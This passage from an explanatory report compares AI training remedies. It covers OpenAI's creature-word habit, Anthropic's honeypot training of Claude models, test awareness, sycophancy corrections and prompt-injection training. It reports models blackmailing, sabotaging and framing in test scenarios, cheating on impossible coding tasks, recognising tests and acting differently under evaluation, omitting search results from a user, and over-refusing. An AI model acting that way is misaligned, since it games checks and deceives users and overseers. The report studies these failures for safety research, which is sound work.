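| Remedy | What it changes | Earliest effect | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retire the Nerdy personality | The prompt behind most mentions | Immediate | Fewer mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking |
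| Remove the reward | The incentive to use the words | Next training run | None |
| Filter out data with creature words | The examples a model could copy | Next training run | None |
| Add an instruction to Codex's developer prompt | The model's instructions in one product | Immediate | None |

Retiring the Nerdy personality could by itself have cut total mentions of the words by about two-thirds, if the responses that would have used it then contained the words as rarely as all others did. The model's weights stayed the same, so the habit remained even though one occasion for it was gone.

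The Codex instruction has the same limit. It was the only quick option for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already trained on the affected data. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who like the creatures. An instruction also works only in products that include it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*, users first noticed GPT-5.5's habit in OpenClaw, a separate tool for running AI agents that doesn't have to use Codex's instructions.

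Removing the reward and filtering the data act closer to the cause, but a word filter can overfit too. It catches only the words on its list, and OpenAI's list had already grown from two creatures to at least six. A model that had learned to mention small, comical animals in general could switch to one that isn't listed, such as a hedgehog. The filter may also discard sensible answers about pigeons, and it doesn't address the overfamiliar tone that users first complained about. OpenAI reports no measurements from a model trained after these changes, so it is unknown whether the fix worked.

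### Claude models with and without honeypot training

Anthropic's production models allow a rough comparison between training close to a test and training far from it. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the only production models the company had trained on synthetic honeypots as of May 2026.

Sonnet 4.5 did extremely well on the scenarios this data resembled. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on how it trained and tested the model, describes about 52,000 prompts based on the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice, both times with its private reasoning turned off. But Kutasov and colleagues report, without giving rates, that in situations far from its honeypot training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models.

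Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 confirms that the company never trained the model on prompts resembling honeypots. Anthropic instead used data much like the advice conversations described earlier. This suggests that the narrow fix overfitted and the broader data generalised.

Anthropic's automated audits, which work much like Petri's and cover hundreds of scenarios, complicate this reading. Sonnet 4.5's score for misaligned behaviour was more than 50% better than Sonnet 4's. Haiku 4.5, the other model with honeypot training, had the best score of any Claude model before Opus 4.5. Both models therefore behaved well across a wide range of situations, although the honeypot training may not have contributed to that. Opus 4.5 then scored significantly better than Haiku 4.5.

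Opus 4.5 did not do better on everything. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, with and without an instruction not to cheat.

| Model | Honeypot training | Cheated, no instruction | Cheated despite the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 30% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 55% | 35% |

Opus 4.5 also showed slight signs of over-refusal. On short, single prompts, it rarely refused, but it did so noticeably more often than other recent Claude models. In the longer audit conversations, Anthropic saw little or no increase in unnecessary refusals.

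### Other differences between the models

The honeypots were only one of many differences. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic also made these changes:

- It applied the methods it had tested on smaller models (constitution documents, stories, better-reasoned responses and more varied RL environments) and revised the rewards.
- It removed environments and data that it suspected of making models think about being tested.
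- It adjusted the training against sycophancy so that the model's disagreement would sound less harsh than Haiku 4.5's.

Opus is also a larger model than Sonnet, and size alone could affect how well good behaviour carries over to new situations. The gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 could come from one or more of these differences. Training a second copy of Opus 4.5 with honeypots added would isolate their effect, but it would be very expensive.

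The controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are therefore much better evidence that honeypot training generalises poorly. Results from the production models are consistent with those experiments and show that a near-zero blackmail rate can coexist with misbehaviour elsewhere, but they can't confirm the cause.

### Learning to recognise a test

Sonnet 4.5's near-zero rate may also overstate how well it would behave outside tests, because the model often recognised them. It voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of Anthropic's audit transcripts. When the UK AI Security Institute examined an early version, the model mentioned being in an evaluation, without being asked, 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. In tests by the non-profit Apollo Research, the figures were 58% for Sonnet 4.5 and 22% for Opus 4.1.

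Anthropic expects this is related to its safety training, which had expanded to cover behaviour similar to that in some of the tests. Several observations fit this explanation. During training, the model remarked on being tested mostly in environments about high-stakes decisions by AI agents. On 100 honeypots very similar to the training data, it made such remarks more than 80% of the time. Anthropic also found that, between early and late post-training, the internal feature that increased most on these honeypots represented fake or suspicious content, while features on ordinary pre-training text hardly changed.

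The model's ability to recognise tests may not have improved. It did about as well as earlier models when the UK institute asked it to sort scenarios into tests and real use. Training seems instead to have made the model consider more readily that it might be in a test.

To find out whether this affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed internal directions associated with fiction, fakery or testing. Beforehand, the model misbehaved in none of the 100 honeypots. Suppressing some directions raised the rate to at most 8% or 9%, while suppressing random features left it at zero. Sonnet 4's normal rate was about 11%.

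Anthropic concludes that test recognition explains some, but not all, of the improvement. These 100 prompts are only weak evidence that anything else contributed, because the difference between 9% and 11% is well within sampling error. In the worst case, nearly all the improvement may have depended on recognising the test. However, this is the worst result from more than a dozen directions, and most gave rates of 5% or less.

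Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. When Anthropic filtered unrealistic messages out of its audits, test awareness fell by about 25% but misaligned behaviour rose by only about 5%. The blogger thezvi adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model improved even in situations that could easily arise in ordinary use, where it had no way to know it was being tested.

Anthropic withheld its full results for Haiku 4.5 on blackmail and related scenarios. In a system card passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company explains that the tests were many variants of three core scenarios, which it expected the model to recognise even when the model did not mention a test. Anthropic therefore no longer trusted the results to represent how the model would behave in a real emergency.

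Opus 4.5 was a partial test of whether honeypot training makes models aware of being tested. Anthropic left out the honeypots and removed other data it suspected of having this effect. An early version mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose during training and ended at about the same level. The company suspects that it had taught the model to think about why a user might be making a request, and that one possible reason is to test the model. Data meant to encourage careful reasoning may therefore also teach a model to recognise tests.

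The awareness seemed to matter less in Opus 4.5. Suppressing it didn't change research sabotage or framing, and some interventions slightly increased blackmail. Anthropic used different directions and tests for the two models, so the results are only roughly comparable.

The trend has continued in Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports that it is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, and that tests and real use can largely be told apart from its internal activity. This awareness has had modest effects on its behaviour so far. Honeypot training probably increases test recognition, but models can evidently learn to recognise tests in other ways.

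### Corrections with side effects

Some of Anthropic's attempts to reduce sycophancy went too far. In one audit of Sonnet 4.5, a simulated user claimed that 10% of Americans were deficient in vitamin D, and the model replied that it was 25% to 40%. In another branch of the same conversation, the user claimed 70%, and the model said 5% to 25%. At least in this case, the model seems to have moved away from whatever the user said, whereas a model that had learned to correct false claims would have given the same range both times. Anthropic describes this as a subtle bias towards the opposite side of extreme claims and notes that it fits with the fall in sycophancy.

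Haiku 4.5's training emphasised disagreement even more. Anthropic tested its models on 260 responses in real conversations where earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 did better than Opus 4.5, but its disagreement could come across as harsh. Anthropic had softened similar training for Opus 4.5 and thinks this may explain that model's lower score. If so, reducing the harshness also weakened the fix for sycophancy. Sonnet 5 shows a milder trade-off. It is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more of its replies are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

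Training Opus 4.5 to resist prompt injection by ignoring malformed or suspicious material in tool results had a stranger side effect. In one test, an early version searched for news about interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. The auditing model, which simulated the search tool, returned invented reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. Opus 4.5 left out these reports and gave the user an upbeat summary based on what it already knew.

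Internal features for ignoring prompt injections and for holding back one's true thoughts were active during this response. Anthropic found the same combination in several training transcripts, including one where the model silently ignored an instruction to write in capitals. Silently ignoring that instruction was good behaviour, but hiding the search results kept relevant information from the user. Anthropic saw only two such omissions in its audits and found no sign of a wider tendency to deceive. It considers the training the most likely cause, though it did not train a version of the model without it for comparison.

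Claude models' improved resistance to harmful system prompts seems to have mostly held. A system prompt that assigned a harmful role could lead earlier models, especially Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, into harmful behaviour. Anthropic set out to reduce this in Sonnet 4.5, and the audit score improved by more than 30%. Susceptibility fell to a new low in Opus 4.5, in which Anthropic could find no clear, serious failures. Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not describe the data behind these improvements, and each release had its own training run, so the gain may have lasted because one correction generalised or because Anthropic repeated the correction for each release.
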